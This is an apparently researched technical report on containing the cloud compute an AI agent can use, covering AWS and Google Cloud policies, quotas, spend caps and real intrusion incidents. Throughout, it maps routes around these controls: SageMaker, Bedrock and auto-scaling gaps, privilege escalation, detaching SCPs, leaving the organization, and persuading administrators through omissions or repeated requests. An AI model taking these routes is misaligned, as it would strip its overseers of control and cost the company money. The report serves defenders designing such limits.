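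The management account is the best place for the budget, because only a budget there can attach an SCP. An agent with AdministratorAccess could also delete a budget in its own account, or remove an IAM policy that the budget had attached to the agent's role.

### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google Cloud introduced spend caps as a public preview in July 2026. They have an important gap for this purpose, because they don't cover Compute Engine. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services:

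- the Gemini API, which gives access to Google's AI models
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the new name for Vertex AI
- Cloud Run
- Cloud Run functions, which run small pieces of code on demand.

Each cap applies to one of these services in one project. Limiting an agent that uses both the Gemini API and Cloud Run takes two caps, and no cap covers its virtual machines.

When costs pass the cap, Google blocks new use of the service. Requests already under way run to completion, and persistent resources stay active and continue to cost money. A long job that an agent started before costs passed the cap might therefore keep running.

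Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, says Google's caps on AI services take effect within minutes because they rely on quick estimates at list prices. Actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear, and Google waits for them when a service has no such estimates. In the formula, cutting the delay from 12 hours to 10 minutes would reduce the excess by a factor of 72.

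Nambi works for Google. Google still advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford, and it charges for any use above the cap that results from the delay.

On the first day of each month, Google resets the spending counted against a cap to zero and unblocks the service. An agent that reached its cap on the 30th could therefore spend the same amount again from the 1st unless somebody intervened.

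Someone with the right permission on the billing account or the project can also lift the cap early. After that, the cap won't take effect again that month unless someone raises the amount. Moving the project to a different billing account also deletes its caps and unblocks any paused services.

An agent should therefore not be allowed to configure spend caps or change the project's billing account. Google emails project owners instructions for lifting a cap, which is another reason not to make an agent an owner.

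For virtual machines, a company can still use Google's older budget alerts to start a program that shuts down a project's resources after spending reaches a threshold, as InfoQ describes. Unlike AWS's budget actions, the program can look for whatever is running at the time, including machines the agent has just launched. But it depends on ordinary billing data, which may be a day old, so the GPU quota still determines how much the agent can use in the meantime. The program should run in a separate project, where the agent can't edit it or turn it off.

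## Which compute do these limits fail to cover?

The sample SCP for the Agents OU allows only two small machine types in EC2, so it blocks the eight-GPU p5.48xlarge there. An agent with AdministratorAccess in that OU could still request a training job on the same kind of machine in Frankfurt through SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service. The rule on machine types applies only to EC2's launch action, and SageMaker starts training jobs with a different action. Every rule is working as AWS documents it.

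Whether a limit covers a machine depends largely on whose identity starts it. On AWS there are four cases:

| Who starts the machine | Example | What an SCP can check |
|---|---|---|
| The caller | The agent launches a virtual machine, directly or through a service that passes on its identity | Every request |
| A service role | A container service launches machines under a role in the account | The request to the service and the launch itself |
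| A service-linked role | An auto-scaling group adds machines when demand rises | Requests to create or change the group, but not later launches |
| The provider's own infrastructure | SageMaker runs a training job, or Lambda runs a function | The request to the service, but not the launch |

### Services that use the caller's permissions

One AWS service often has to call another to finish a task. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains how the first service can pass on the caller's identity. In its example, a role downloads an encrypted file from S3, and S3 calls AWS's key service to decrypt it. The key service checks the role's permissions again, so the download works only if the role has access to both the file and the key.

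CloudFormation, which creates resources from a template, can work the same way. If an agent puts a forbidden GPU machine in a template, the SCP blocks the launch just as it would block a direct request to EC2.

If a rule on machine types exempts requests that AWS services forward on a user's behalf, an agent could obtain through another service the machines it can't launch itself. AWS tells companies to include this exemption in rules that accept requests only from their own network addresses, because those rules could otherwise block forwarded requests.

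### Services that use a service role

A service role is an ordinary role that a customer creates in its own account for an AWS service to use. An agent that sets up work for the service can choose any role it has permission to pass to that service. The service then acts with the role's permissions instead of the agent's.

SCPs cover service roles like any other role in a member account, but they never restrict service-linked roles. AWS re:Post's *How do I allow EKS Auto Mode, ECS Managed Instances, and Lambda* identifies three managed services that launch rules can block, two that run containers and one that runs Lambda functions on EC2 machines. Because their launches can be blocked, these services presumably launch machines through an ordinary role or with the caller's permissions.

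The limits on the agent's own role don't apply to a service role. A permissions boundary might forbid the agent to launch GPU machines, but a service role without that boundary could still launch them for the agent. The same applies if a company has exempted a deployment tool's role from an SCP and the agent can pass that role to a service. The company should name the roles the agent may pass and check that each has the limits intended for the agent.

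### Auto-scaling and service-linked roles

A service-linked role belongs to a single AWS service. Only that service can use it, and the customer can't edit its permissions. According to AWS's *Service-linked roles for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*, the auto-scaling role can create, start, stop and terminate EC2 machines. AWS creates it automatically the first time someone with the necessary permissions sets up an auto-scaling group.

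An SCP can still block an agent from creating or updating one of these groups. AWS's *Control Amazon EC2 launch template usage in Auto Scaling groups* describes how AWS checks such a change by making a trial launch request with the agent's permissions, without starting a machine. If the agent lacks permission for the launch, AWS rejects the change. Later launches use the service-linked role, so an SCP doesn't affect them.

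The trial request tests only the current launch template, a saved description of the machines to start. If a group always uses the latest version of its template rather than a fixed one, and someone edits the template, AWS launches the new kind of machine without checking the editor's permissions. AWS's *Use Amazon EC2 launch templates to control launching Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) gives a similar warning about EC2 Fleet and Spot Fleet, which launch groups of machines from one request.

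AWS advises customers to let only suitable administrators create template versions. A policy can also require a fixed version number whenever someone creates or updates an auto-scaling group. If the agent doesn't need auto-scaling or fleets, denying both is safer.

Rules on machine types can also miss requests that describe a machine's attributes instead of naming a type. AWS says that if people can launch machines from templates, it currently has no effective way to completely prevent them from getting types the rule forbids. A company that relies on such a rule should test it with templates as well as direct launches. Quotas are a useful backstop because EC2 machines count towards the account's quota whichever identity launched them. If the quotas for GPU machines are zero, an auto-scaling group can't add any.

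### What declarative policies add

Declarative policies restrict service-linked roles, as AWS's *Declarative policies* confirms. A declarative policy fixes a setting inside the service itself, so the setting applies to every identity. According to AWS's *Amazon Web Services announces declarative policies* (2024), the setting also stays in place when AWS adds features or the customer adds accounts.

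These policies don't limit the type or number of machines. AWS's *EC2 policies*, which uses a newer name for them, lists six settings. Three prevent public access to networks, disk images and disk copies. The others cover access to a machine's console, the defaults for a service that gives a machine information about itself, and which disk images the account may use.

The disk image setting is the most useful of the six for controlling what an auto-scaling group launches. If a company permits only its own image, the group can't start a machine from a different one, even through the service-linked role. This gives the company some control over the machine's software, but the machine can still be any size.

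### Managed services with their own machines

Denying an agent permission to launch EC2 machines wouldn't stop it from starting a SageMaker training job, because SageMaker supplies the machines. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* lists permission to start the job and permission to pass a role to SageMaker as requirements, but not permission to launch EC2 machines. Denying the role that permission wouldn't stop the job either, because SageMaker uses the role for tasks such as fetching training data from S3.

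A company can still limit the machines SageMaker uses, but it needs a second rule because SageMaker has its own condition for machine types. That condition works for training jobs, notebooks and clusters. AWS doesn't list it for AutoML jobs, which build models automatically, so the simplest solution is to deny those jobs entirely. Another condition covers a job's maximum run time. A policy could use it to refuse any training job longer than an hour, although the agent could start another when the first finished.

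SageMaker's quotas are separate too, and EC2's quotas don't count its machines. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI endpoints and quotas* gives these defaults for new accounts, in each region:

| Quota | Default | Can AWS raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in one training job | 20 | Yes |
| Longest training job | 432,000 seconds (5 days) | Yes |
| Machines in one HyperPod cluster, for large training runs | 20 | Yes |
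| AutoML jobs at once | 1 | Yes |
| Longest AutoML job | 2,592,000 seconds (30 days) | No |

If all 20 machines had eight GPUs, one five-day training job would use 19,200 GPU-hours, more than three times what the p5.48xlarge in the EC2 quota example provides in a month. An agent in a new account is unlikely to get that much, because SageMaker also has quotas for individual machine types. For example, AWS limits the number of p5.48xlarge machines that an account can reserve through SageMaker's training plans. An administrator who has checked only the EC2 quotas won't have seen these SageMaker quotas.

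AWS also supplies the machines for ordinary Lambda functions and for Fargate, its service for running containers without managing servers. An SCP can stop an agent from creating or running functions. But a schedule or a newly uploaded file can also start a function, and the AWS service involved may request the run under its own identity, so denying the agent permission to run functions might not stop those it has already set up.

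On Google Cloud, a constraint on virtual-machine types should also cover machines that a managed instance group adds, because it matters less who starts the machine. Vertex AI training jobs still need their own constraint.

### Model inference uses compute without starting a machine

An agent can also use a great deal of compute for inference, which means running a trained model, by sending requests to a hosted AI model. The model runs on the provider's machines, which other customers may share, so no new machine appears in the agent's account and no rule on machine types applies.

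The amount of compute this involves depends on how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes. Each token takes about two operations for every parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. To match the 8.3 × 10²¹ FLOP that the p5.48xlarge provides in a month, an agent would have to process about 41 billion tokens, or roughly 950,000 a minute. A thousand copies of an agent could do that at about 16 tokens a second each, counting both the text they read and the text they write.

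Through inference, the agent can run many instances of a capable model at once, but it can't run arbitrary programs on the provider's GPUs as it could on a GPU machine. Some model services also offer training. Bedrock, for example, has actions for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.

Region rules may not limit inference. In the setup that AWS is releasing to a small number of customers, an SCP denies most requests outside the project's chosen region and two US regions. AWS exempts 14 Bedrock actions from this rule, including those that run a model. If a project's region is Frankfurt, its agent can't launch a machine in Tokyo, but the region rule doesn't stop it from using a model there.

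AWS doesn't explain the exemption, but it probably exists because Bedrock can send a request to another region when the first is busy, which a strict rule would prevent. Companies that write their own region rules can omit it. The sample SCP for the Agents OU omits it, so the SCP blocks direct use of Bedrock outside Frankfurt.

An SCP can also block particular models. Sonrai Security's *5 AWS AI Controls Every Security Team Should Have* points out that Bedrock has a second set of permissions, called bedrock-mantle, for requests made with OpenAI's software tools. A rule for the ordinary Bedrock permissions doesn't cover these requests, so a company that wants to block a model has to block it in both. Sonrai also says that in early 2026 it found a way to bypass an SCP using long-term Bedrock keys. AWS's list of exceptions to SCPs doesn't mention this bypass, and Sonrai recommends denying the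 creation and use of those keys.

SCPs can't count tokens, so quotas and spending limits have to control how many an agent uses. Bedrock has its own quotas for this, usually set per minute for each model. Google Cloud's spend caps are more useful for limiting token use than for limiting virtual machines.

Blocking all inference is difficult if the agent runs on a Bedrock model, because the agent may need permission to run inference to work. The company could call the agent's model from a separate account with its own quota, using credentials the agent can't access, and deny Bedrock in the account where the agent works.

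### A short list of permitted services

A service-level allow list closes many of these gaps. The nightly data job might need only EC2, S3 and CloudWatch. If the SCPs allow only those three, the agent can't use SageMaker, Bedrock or Lambda, and it can't create an auto-scaling group, because auto-scaling has its own permissions.

An allow list has to be short to be useful. The SCP that AWS publishes for its free plan in the new setup permits well over 100 services, including EC2, SageMaker, Bedrock and Lambda, which leaves every route to compute described so far at least partly open. The same SCP therefore has separate rules against Spot machines, EC2 Fleet and buying capacity in advance. A company that permits EC2 for its agent may need similar rules, because allowing all of EC2 also allows EC2 Fleet.

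Companies that can't use a short list can start from the longest SCP that AWS uses to enforce spend limits. It names actions that create resources in dozens of services, including resources an administrator might overlook, such as data-processing clusters, notebooks and servers for building software. But it omits several actions that can start machines in SageMaker alone, and AWS could add more.

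### Resources that were running before the rule

A running machine can compute for weeks without sending AWS a request, so a new SCP usually leaves it running, as does a new organization policy on Google Cloud. The SCP applies to any later request to AWS from software on the machine, so it might stop the software from saving its results to S3, but not from using the GPUs.

A SageMaker job can depend even less on requests. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* describes a setting that gives the job's containers no AWS credentials or outside network access, so SageMaker moves data in and out for them. This protects against software that might misuse credentials, but it also means that new permissions policies don't affect what the containers do. Someone has to stop the job or wait for it to reach its maximum run time.

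An allow list that leaves out SageMaker blocks requests to stop SageMaker jobs as well as requests to start them, even for an administrator in the account. The company should therefore block new jobs with a narrow Deny, then stop the existing ones, and only then attach the allow list. It should do the same for auto-scaling groups, which might otherwise keep adding machines. If an administrator has already attached the list, someone has to loosen it briefly or exempt a human's role.

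### Compute outside the organization

None of these policies covers compute that the agent obtains outside the company's cloud organization. That compute could be in another company's AWS account, with another cloud provider, behind an outside model's API, or on a GPU server in the company's own office.

To use this compute, an agent needs a way to connect to it and usually credentials or a means of payment. A developer's laptop may have all of these, because it often stores keys for several providers. Removing keys the agent doesn't need takes little effort and works regardless of the provider's policies.

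Network limits can block an agent's connection to outside compute. For outside AWS accounts, AWS's *Perimeter implementation* combines two kinds of policy. An SCP limits which resources the company's own roles can use. A second policy, applied to the VPC endpoints that privately connect the company's AWS network to AWS services, can refuse credentials from other organizations. An agent that obtained an outside account's key couldn't use it through those endpoints, but it could still send the request over the ordinary internet if its machine has access.

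The company therefore needs to restrict internet access as well. The declarative policy on public network access can block the usual gateway between AWS networks and the internet, even if someone in the account tries to reopen it. If the agent has to reach a few outside addresses, the company can send the agent's traffic through a firewall that permits only those.

Managed services can have their own routes to the internet. According to AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Access to Resources in your Amazon VPC*, SageMaker's job containers access AWS resources such as S3 over the internet by default, and AWS recommends running them in a private network. An agent whose own machine has no internet access might therefore start a training job that has it. SageMaker has condition keys for network isolation and for the network a job uses, so an SCP can deny jobs that aren't isolated or don't run in a private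 network.

These network limits don't restrict a coding assistant on a laptop, because it uses the laptop's connection. They are also hard to apply to an agent that needs to browse the web, because other providers' services are on the web too. The company has to rely mainly on withholding outside credentials and payment details from such an agent.

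## Which limits survive if the agent gains more permissions?

An agent may gain permissions that nobody meant to give it, which security engineers call privilege escalation. This can happen without malicious intent. An agent that gets an access error may look for another way to finish its task and find a role that grants the access it needs.

If the agent gains more permissions, P grows in the formula E = (P ∩ B ∩ A) ∖ D, where P is the set of requests that the agent's own policies grant. The permissions boundary (B) and the SCPs (A and D) still exclude the same requests. A limit fails only if the new permissions let the agent change the limit or act through an identity that the limit doesn't cover.

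### Five ways to gain permissions

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations to find those that can pass permissions from one identity to another. They grouped these operations into 219 templates in five categories. The current version of their paper dates from 2026.

| Category | How the agent gains permissions | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | It asks AWS to add permissions to an identity it controls | 15 |
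| Permission delegation | It gets a service, such as CloudFormation, to change an identity's permissions for it | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | It joins a group or takes on a role that already has the permissions | 6 |
| Code execution | It changes code that runs under another identity | 42 |
| Credential takeover | It creates or resets a key or password for another identity | 7 |

The numbers cover possible routes, not how often anyone uses them, but they suggest that removing an agent's IAM permissions may not be enough. For example, changing a Lambda function's code isn't an IAM action, yet the new code runs with the function's role.

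An agent can also gain permissions indirectly. Suppose it can edit a function's code, and the function's role can switch to another role that can launch machines. The agent's own policies don't include permission to launch machines, but it can still launch them by editing the function to switch roles.

Hu and Khurshid's program, TAC, finds such paths by modeling the account as a graph, with an arrow wherever permissions could pass between identities. It starts with the agent's permissions, works out which arrows the agent could use, adds the permissions gained that way, and repeats until it finds no new ones. The process always ends, because the set of permissions only grows and an account has a finite number of them. An administrator who wants to know the most an agent could do should use this final set as P in the formula.

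### How well tools find these paths

Hu and Khurshid compared TAC with three older tools on 533 configurations, each containing at least one escalation path. A language model wrote 500 of them, which the researchers checked by hand. Another 31 came from a public set of small exercises, and two came from real companies through a security startup. The table shows the share of escalations each tool missed.

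| Tool | 500 synthetic cases | 31 public cases | 2 real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

The older tools look for a fixed list of known patterns or follow only certain links between users and roles. Both real cases involved paths of five or more steps. TAC took less than a second on most cases and up to 40 seconds on the largest real case.

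The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers used the same AWS documentation and earlier studies to build the templates and generate the synthetic cases, and they gave the language model the public exercises as examples. The two real cases are the best evidence, but they are few, and the researchers can't publish the details. New AWS services may also need new templates.

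TAC can also work without access to the whole configuration, which might suit a company that doesn't want to show an outside auditor everything. It then relies on questions that the customer may decline to answer. In this mode it missed 27% of the synthetic cases after 100 questions, but found both real ones within 60 questions.

For limits on compute, TAC's main weakness is that its model leaves out SCPs and permissions boundaries. It might report that an agent can gain permission to launch GPU machines when an SCP would block every launch. *SkyEye* (2025), another paper on AWS permissions, argues that determining what a principal can do requires considering all the layers together, including SCPs, boundaries and session policies. An administrator can use TAC to estimate P but still has to check the result against the limits above it.

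### What holds at each level of control

In each column of the next table, the agent has only its ordinary role plus the control named at the top.

| Limit | Another role in the same account or project | Administrator of the account or project | Holder of delegated policy authority | Administrator of the organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions boundary (AWS) | Holds only if the other role has the boundary too | Fails unless an SCP protects it | Holds, but the agent can remove an SCP that protects it | Fails, because the agent can enter the account as an administrator |
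| SCP (AWS) | Holds, because it covers every ordinary role in the account | Holds, because nobody in the account can edit it | Fails wherever the delegation applies | Fails, because the agent can detach it |
| Organization policy (Google Cloud) | Holds unless the other role can set policies or attach an exempting tag | Holds, because an owner can't normally set policies | Fails wherever the authority applies | Fails, because the agent can give itself the authority |
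| Service quota | Holds unless the other role can request an increase | Holds only if a rule from above blocks requests | Holds, but the agent can remove an SCP that blocks requests | Only the provider's review remains |
| Spending limit | Holds unless the other role can manage it | Fails if the account or project manages its own limit | Holds, unless it works by attaching an SCP that the agent can detach | Fails, because the agent can raise or remove it |

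If an agent is an administrator of its own account and also holds delegated authority over service control policies (SCPs), it can remove the SCP that protects its permissions boundary and then remove the boundary.

A project owner on Google Cloud normally can't set organization policies, but a custom role can include the permissions to do so. A company should therefore test whether an owner can create such a role for itself.

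### Why an SCP can survive the loss of an account

AWS stores SCPs in the organization, not in the accounts they restrict. An administrator in an ordinary member account can write any IAM policy there, but none of those policies can grant authority over the organization.

Suppose an agent takes over its account completely, including the root user. P now contains every request. If nothing protects the boundary, the agent can remove it, so B also contains everything. The formula then reduces to:

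E = A ∖ D

An agent with complete control of the account can delete any Deny statement inside it, so D now contains only what the SCPs deny. The agent can use the account's own users and roles to do anything except what the SCPs deny. This limit doesn't apply to service-linked roles or to any roles that the SCPs exempt.

According to AWS's main documentation on SCPs, they restrict a member account's root user except in a few listed tasks. An AWS blog post says the root user can bypass SCPs, but this is probably wrong or a loose reference to those tasks. The post's advice is still sound. A company can delete root passwords and keys in its member accounts from the management account, and new member accounts no longer have them by default.

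A permissions boundary can survive only if something outside the account protects it. AWS protects some of its own roles this way in a setup it is releasing to a small number of customers. An SCP there prevents everyone except a single AWS-managed role from taking twelve actions on those roles, including replacing or removing their boundaries. The SCP doesn't protect roles that customers create, so an agent's role would need a similar rule. AWS's list doesn't include changes to the boundary policy itself, so a company that copies the rule should also deny those.

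A quota depends on the SCP in the same way. AWS's published SCPs for that setup don't deny quota requests or support cases, so an administrator inside a project could still request a higher quota.

The sample SCP and the default quota together limit the agent in the Agents OU to two t3.large machines. If AWS granted a request for 1,000 vCPUs, the agent could run 500. If the SCP also denied quota requests and support cases, the limit would stay at two unless AWS raised the quota automatically. These figures assume that the SCPs block SageMaker and other sources of compute.

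On Google Cloud, a deny policy on the parent folder might block a project owner's quota requests, if Google supports denying the permissions involved. Google's optional quota adjuster can also raise a quota by about 10–20% each time peak usage comes close to it, so four to eight increases would double the quota. The adjuster makes no requests for quotas with a manual cap, so a company can prevent these increases by setting a cap on the agent's project, provided the agent can't remove it.

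Spending limits are the easiest for an account administrator to remove, since the owner of an AWS project can raise its spend limit. The owner cannot change a budget in the management account.

If an agent gains control of the management account, the company can no longer rely on any of these limits. The agent can detach the SCPs, enter member accounts and raise the spending limits. Existing quotas still apply until AWS changes them, but the company can no longer control who requests an increase. The agent can also run compute in the management account itself, up to that account's quotas, because SCPs don't apply there.

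In Google Cloud, the weak point comparable to a management account is the super administrator of the company's Google user directory, which is outside the tree of folders and projects. A super administrator can grant anyone the Organization Administrator role, according to Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices*. Whoever holds that role can then grant themselves the Organization Policy Administrator role. Google recommends keeping the super administrator's account separate from the group that runs the organization day to day. An agent that can reset employees' passwords should not be able to reset the super administrator's.

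### Trust between the management account and its members

Companies normally need a way to access their member accounts from the management account. When a company creates an account within its organization, AWS adds a role called OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which, according to AWS re:Post, gives the management account administrator-level access to the new account. Existing accounts that join the organization don't get the role automatically.

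This trust doesn't help an agent in a member account gain access to the management account. To use the role, someone has to sign in from the management account and have permission to assume the role. An agent that controls a member account can change who may use the role, but the role would only give the agent administrator access to an account it already controls. The role belongs to the member account, so SCPs restrict it too.

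If the company has exempted this role from its SCPs, perhaps so that its administrators can make repairs, an agent that controls the account could let itself use the role and escape the limits. The company should either remove the exemption or add an SCP that stops anyone inside the account from changing the role.

It is more dangerous for the management account to trust a member account than the reverse. A company might create a role in the management account for reading bills and let a program in a member account use it. If the agent takes over that member account, it can read the bills too. That may be harmless at first, but service control policies don't restrict roles in the management account, and someone might later give this role more permissions for an unrelated reason. An administrator should check every role in the management account and who can use it.

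Centralized root access creates another link between accounts by letting authorized people and programs open short root sessions in member accounts. AWS re:Post's *Centralized Root Access in AWS Organizations* recommends limiting these sessions to administrators and automated tools that specifically need them, and managing the feature from the security team's own account. An agent with this access could act as the root user in many accounts, each with its own quotas. Those accounts' SCPs would still apply, but an SCP attached only to the Agents OU wouldn't cover accounts outside it.

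### Deployment pipelines

A deployment pipeline automatically takes new code from a shared repository, tests it and applies it to the cloud. Pipelines often have administrator permissions because they have to create many kinds of resources. An agent that writes code for a pipeline may be able to use those permissions without holding the pipeline's role.

How much this lets the agent do depends on what the pipeline can change. If it can deploy only to the agent's own account, the agent effectively becomes an administrator there, but the SCPs still hold. If the same pipeline also deploys the organization's SCPs, the agent can propose a change to its own limits. The SCP then survives only if a person notices and rejects the change or the pipeline rejects it automatically. The same applies to Google Cloud organization policies if a pipeline can set them, as in Knoll's example.

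Someone who can edit the pipeline's configuration, its test scripts or the software packages it downloads may be able to run code with the pipeline's permissions, even without editing the policy files. Requiring human approval for changes to policy files won't help if the agent can freely change a script that runs in the same pipeline.

Some pipelines don't need to run in the management account. According to AWS's *Best practices for the management account*, a delegated administrator account can run CloudFormation StackSets, a tool that sets up the same resources in many accounts. Running a pipeline from that account makes a mistake in it less damaging, but the pipeline may still be able to create roles across the organization.

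The safest arrangement is a separate pipeline for organization policies, with a repository that the agent can't write to. The agent may still need to read the policies to write code that complies with them. For ordinary pipelines, Hu and Khurshid suggest scanning every change to IAM permissions before deployment. Most of their test cases ran quickly enough that a scan would barely delay a release. The agent must not be able to edit the scan or turn it off.

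### If the account leaves the organization

The most direct way for an agent to free an account from its SCPs is to remove the account from the organization, which doesn't require editing any policies. But an independent account is billed separately, so AWS may require a valid payment method, contact details, a verified phone number and a support plan before the account can leave. An agent without access to a payment card might fail at this step, although an account that was once independent may already have these details on file.

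Since November 2025, an AWS account has been able to move to another organization without first becoming a standalone account. AWS (2025) introduced this to simplify mergers and similar transfers, and it removes the need to enter a new payment method. The other organization has to invite the account, so an agent would need outside help or an organization of its own.

If an agent's account were transferred directly to another organization, it would be subject to that organization's policies, which might not restrict compute. AWS presents direct transfers as safer because the account is always subject to some organization's policies, but that safety depends on both organizations setting sensible limits.

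The company might not notice the transfer immediately. When a member account accepts an invitation, AWS records this in that account's activity log, not the management account's. AWS also emails the owner of "the organization's management account", which seems to mean the management account of the organization the account has joined. It would be sensible to copy the agent account's logs to another account and set an alarm for these events.

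Preventing an account from leaving its organization is simpler. The account needs permission to leave whether it is becoming independent or accepting a transfer, so an SCP that denies that permission blocks both. AWS now adds such an SCP by default, but only to organizations created through its website after July 10, 2026. Older organizations, and new ones created from the command line or with code, have it only if someone adds it.

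Some companies regularly let accounts leave the organization, for example because they manage accounts for clients. AWS suggests that they create a separate OU without the rule against leaving. The management account moves each account there shortly before it leaves. The agent's account should never be in that OU. If accounts don't need to leave on their own, the company doesn't need this OU, because the management account can remove them itself.

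If an account leaves the organization, the company may still be able to access it, because AWS doesn't delete the role that gave the former management account access. An administrator could use that role to stop the machines, but the agent could delete it first, since an SCP that used to protect the role would no longer apply. The account's quotas may also change when it leaves, but AWS doesn't say whether they go up or down, so the company shouldn't count on them shrinking.

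### Persuading an administrator

An agent that can't change a limit can still ask a person to change it, and often the company wants it to. For example, the sample constraint on Google Cloud includes an instruction to ask the cloud team if the agent needs a larger machine. Some of those requests will be reasonable, but approving a bad one has the same effect as an attacker removing the limit.

An agent can persuade an administrator to raise a limit without lying. It may sincerely report that a job will miss its deadline without eight GPUs, but leave out a slower method that would work on the machines it has. It may also pass on a false claim that an outsider planted in a document. An administrator who has approved thirty harmless requests from the agent may not read the next one carefully. If the agent can send messages from an employee's account, the administrator may not know that the request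 came from the agent.

Many companies require a second person to approve important changes. This protects against a careless or dishonest administrator, and against an agent that has obtained one administrator's credentials. The delay also gives people time to think of a reason to refuse.

Requiring a second administrator's approval adds more protection against persuasion when the two people judge independently. If one administrator wrongly approves one bad request in ten, adding a second who is equally fallible but judges independently reduces that to one in a hundred. If the second usually trusts the first, and approves half of the bad requests that the first has approved, one in twenty gets through.

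An agent can also ask repeatedly. The table shows how many bad requests it would have to make to have a better than even chance that at least one succeeds, assuming each attempt is independent.

| Approval | Bad requests that get through | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | 1 in 10 | 7 |
| Two, but the second often trusts the first | 1 in 20 | 14 |
| Two who judge independently | 1 in 100 | 69 |

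The rates are invented, and real attempts wouldn't be independent, since after several refusals an administrator may become suspicious or give in. But an agent can write 69 requests in a few minutes, so the company should limit how often the agent can ask and show each reviewer the earlier refusals.

The second reviewer adds little if both reviewers read the same summary written by the agent. One of them should ask the employee responsible for the job for the reason behind the request. Both should see the exact change and its effect on compute, such as "from 8 GPUs to 64 until Friday". A reviewer who sees only a policy file with one altered line may not realize that the change permits eight times as much compute.

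The two-approval rule also has to be technically enforced. If a pipeline requires two approvals but an administrator can edit the same SCP on AWS's website, the agent still only has to persuade that administrator. Provider staff who review quota requests don't count as a second approval.

AWS's advice on accounts that need to leave an organization is a reasonable model for other exceptions. AWS recommends a written business justification, an explanation of why the standard process won't work, approval from both the security and IT administration teams, and a time limit. The time limit is especially useful for compute. If the larger quota or looser policy expires automatically, the company pays for a few days of extra machines after a mistaken approval, and the agent has to justify its request again to get more. On AWS, where lowering a quota takes a support case, it may be easier to leave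 the quota alone and run the approved job in another account that the agent doesn't control.

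## What do incidents and tests show about these limits?

AWS and Google document how their limits should work, but there is little public evidence of how the limits perform when someone tries to exceed them. Most of that evidence comes from thefts and accidents in accounts where a limit was missing or loose. There is almost no evidence of correctly set limits failing, which would be more worrying. But incident reports are weak evidence on whether such failures happen, because they seldom mention which SCPs, permissions boundaries or quotas were in force.

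### An intruder with administrator permissions

In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) of the cloud security company Sysdig describe a break-in at an AWS customer on 28 November 2025. The intruder found credentials in storage that the customer had left open to the public. The credentials belonged to a user who could read much of the account, change the code of Lambda functions and make limited use of Bedrock. One function ran with an administrator role, and the intruder used it to gain administrator permissions within eight minutes. Hu and Khurshid's list classes this kind of escalation as code execution.

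The intruder's code referred to an online repository that doesn't exist, and the intruder tried made-up account numbers such as 123456789012. Brucato and Clark take these as signs that a language model wrote the code and helped make decisions. The evidence is circumstantial, and a person may have directed every step. This uncertainty makes little difference to the limits, because AWS checks a request the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

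The intruder then tried five times to launch a p5.48xlarge, the machine with eight H100 GPUs. Each attempt failed with an "Insufficient capacity" error, which means that AWS had no such machine free, not that the customer had set a limit. The intruder instead launched a p4d.24xlarge, which has eight older A100 GPUs, and shut it down after five minutes for unknown reasons. Those five minutes used about two-thirds of a GPU-hour and cost $2.73 at the hourly price that Brucato and Clark give. A month would have cost the customer roughly $23,600.

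Brucato and Clark don't list the account's SCPs or quotas, but the successful launch gives some evidence about both. A p4d.24xlarge has 96 vCPUs, and the default quota for its group is 0, so the quota must already have risen to at least 96. It was probably 192 or more, because AWS normally returns a different error when a launch would exceed the quota. With the default quota, the launch would have failed and the intruder would have had to ask AWS for an increase. The account was a member account, so an SCP could have blocked GPU machines even for an administrator, but evidently none did. Brucato and Clark recommend adding an SCP that does.

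The intruder also ran nine AI models through Bedrock, sometimes in other regions. There is no figure for how much the intruder used them. Processing 1.5 million tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters takes about as much computing as the GPU machine could do in its five minutes, so the models may well have accounted for most of the compute. A GPU quota of zero would not have limited this use.

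The intruder did fail to enter the management account. They tried to use OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which AWS creates only in member accounts. Because they had guessed the name of a role that didn't exist there, the failure is little evidence of how well the customer had protected its existing roles.

### Mining up to the quota

People who steal cloud credentials to mine cryptocurrency want as much compute as they can get, so their attacks are a rough test of quotas. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign against several customers that began on 2 November 2025 (see also The Hacker News, 2025). The attackers used stolen credentials with what AWS calls "admin-like privileges". They checked each account's EC2 quotas before launching anything, and had mining software running within 10 minutes of getting in.

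The attackers set up 14 auto-scaling groups, each set to start with 20 machines and grow to as many as 999. Together, the groups requested 280 machines at the start and could have requested nearly 14,000, but AWS doesn't say how many the attackers got. Some groups used Spot machines with GPUs or other AI chips, while others used ordinary On-Demand machines, so the attackers could draw on both sets of quotas. After using up the auto-scaling quotas, they launched more machines directly to consume the rest of the EC2 quota.

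The EC2 quotas therefore seem to have set the maximum compute the attackers could take from EC2. This is the best evidence in any of these incidents that a quota limits someone who wants to exceed it, but AWS doesn't give the victims' quotas, the total compute stolen or how long the thefts lasted. It also doesn't mention whether anyone asked for a quota increase. An attacker with administrator permissions could have asked, but might have expected the victim to notice before AWS replied.

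Under AWS's default quotas, none of the GPU machines would have launched, and the 5 vCPUs allowed for ordinary machines wouldn't have been enough for even one c6a.4xlarge, the 16-vCPU type in AWS's example. The victims' quotas were higher, presumably for good business reasons, so they lost more.

EC2 quotas didn't cover everything the attackers used. They also created dozens of container clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack, and ran mining software on Fargate. In AWS's example, one request is for ten containers with 16 vCPUs each. One such request to each of 50 clusters would have totaled 8,000 vCPUs, though Fargate's own quotas probably kept the real number far lower. Permitting only a short list of services might have blocked this compute entirely.

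The attackers also turned on a setting that protects machines from deletion, so victims had to turn it off before they could delete the machines. AWS warns that this can disrupt automated responses. A company that relies on a program to delete machines after a budget alert should check that the program can also delete protected ones.

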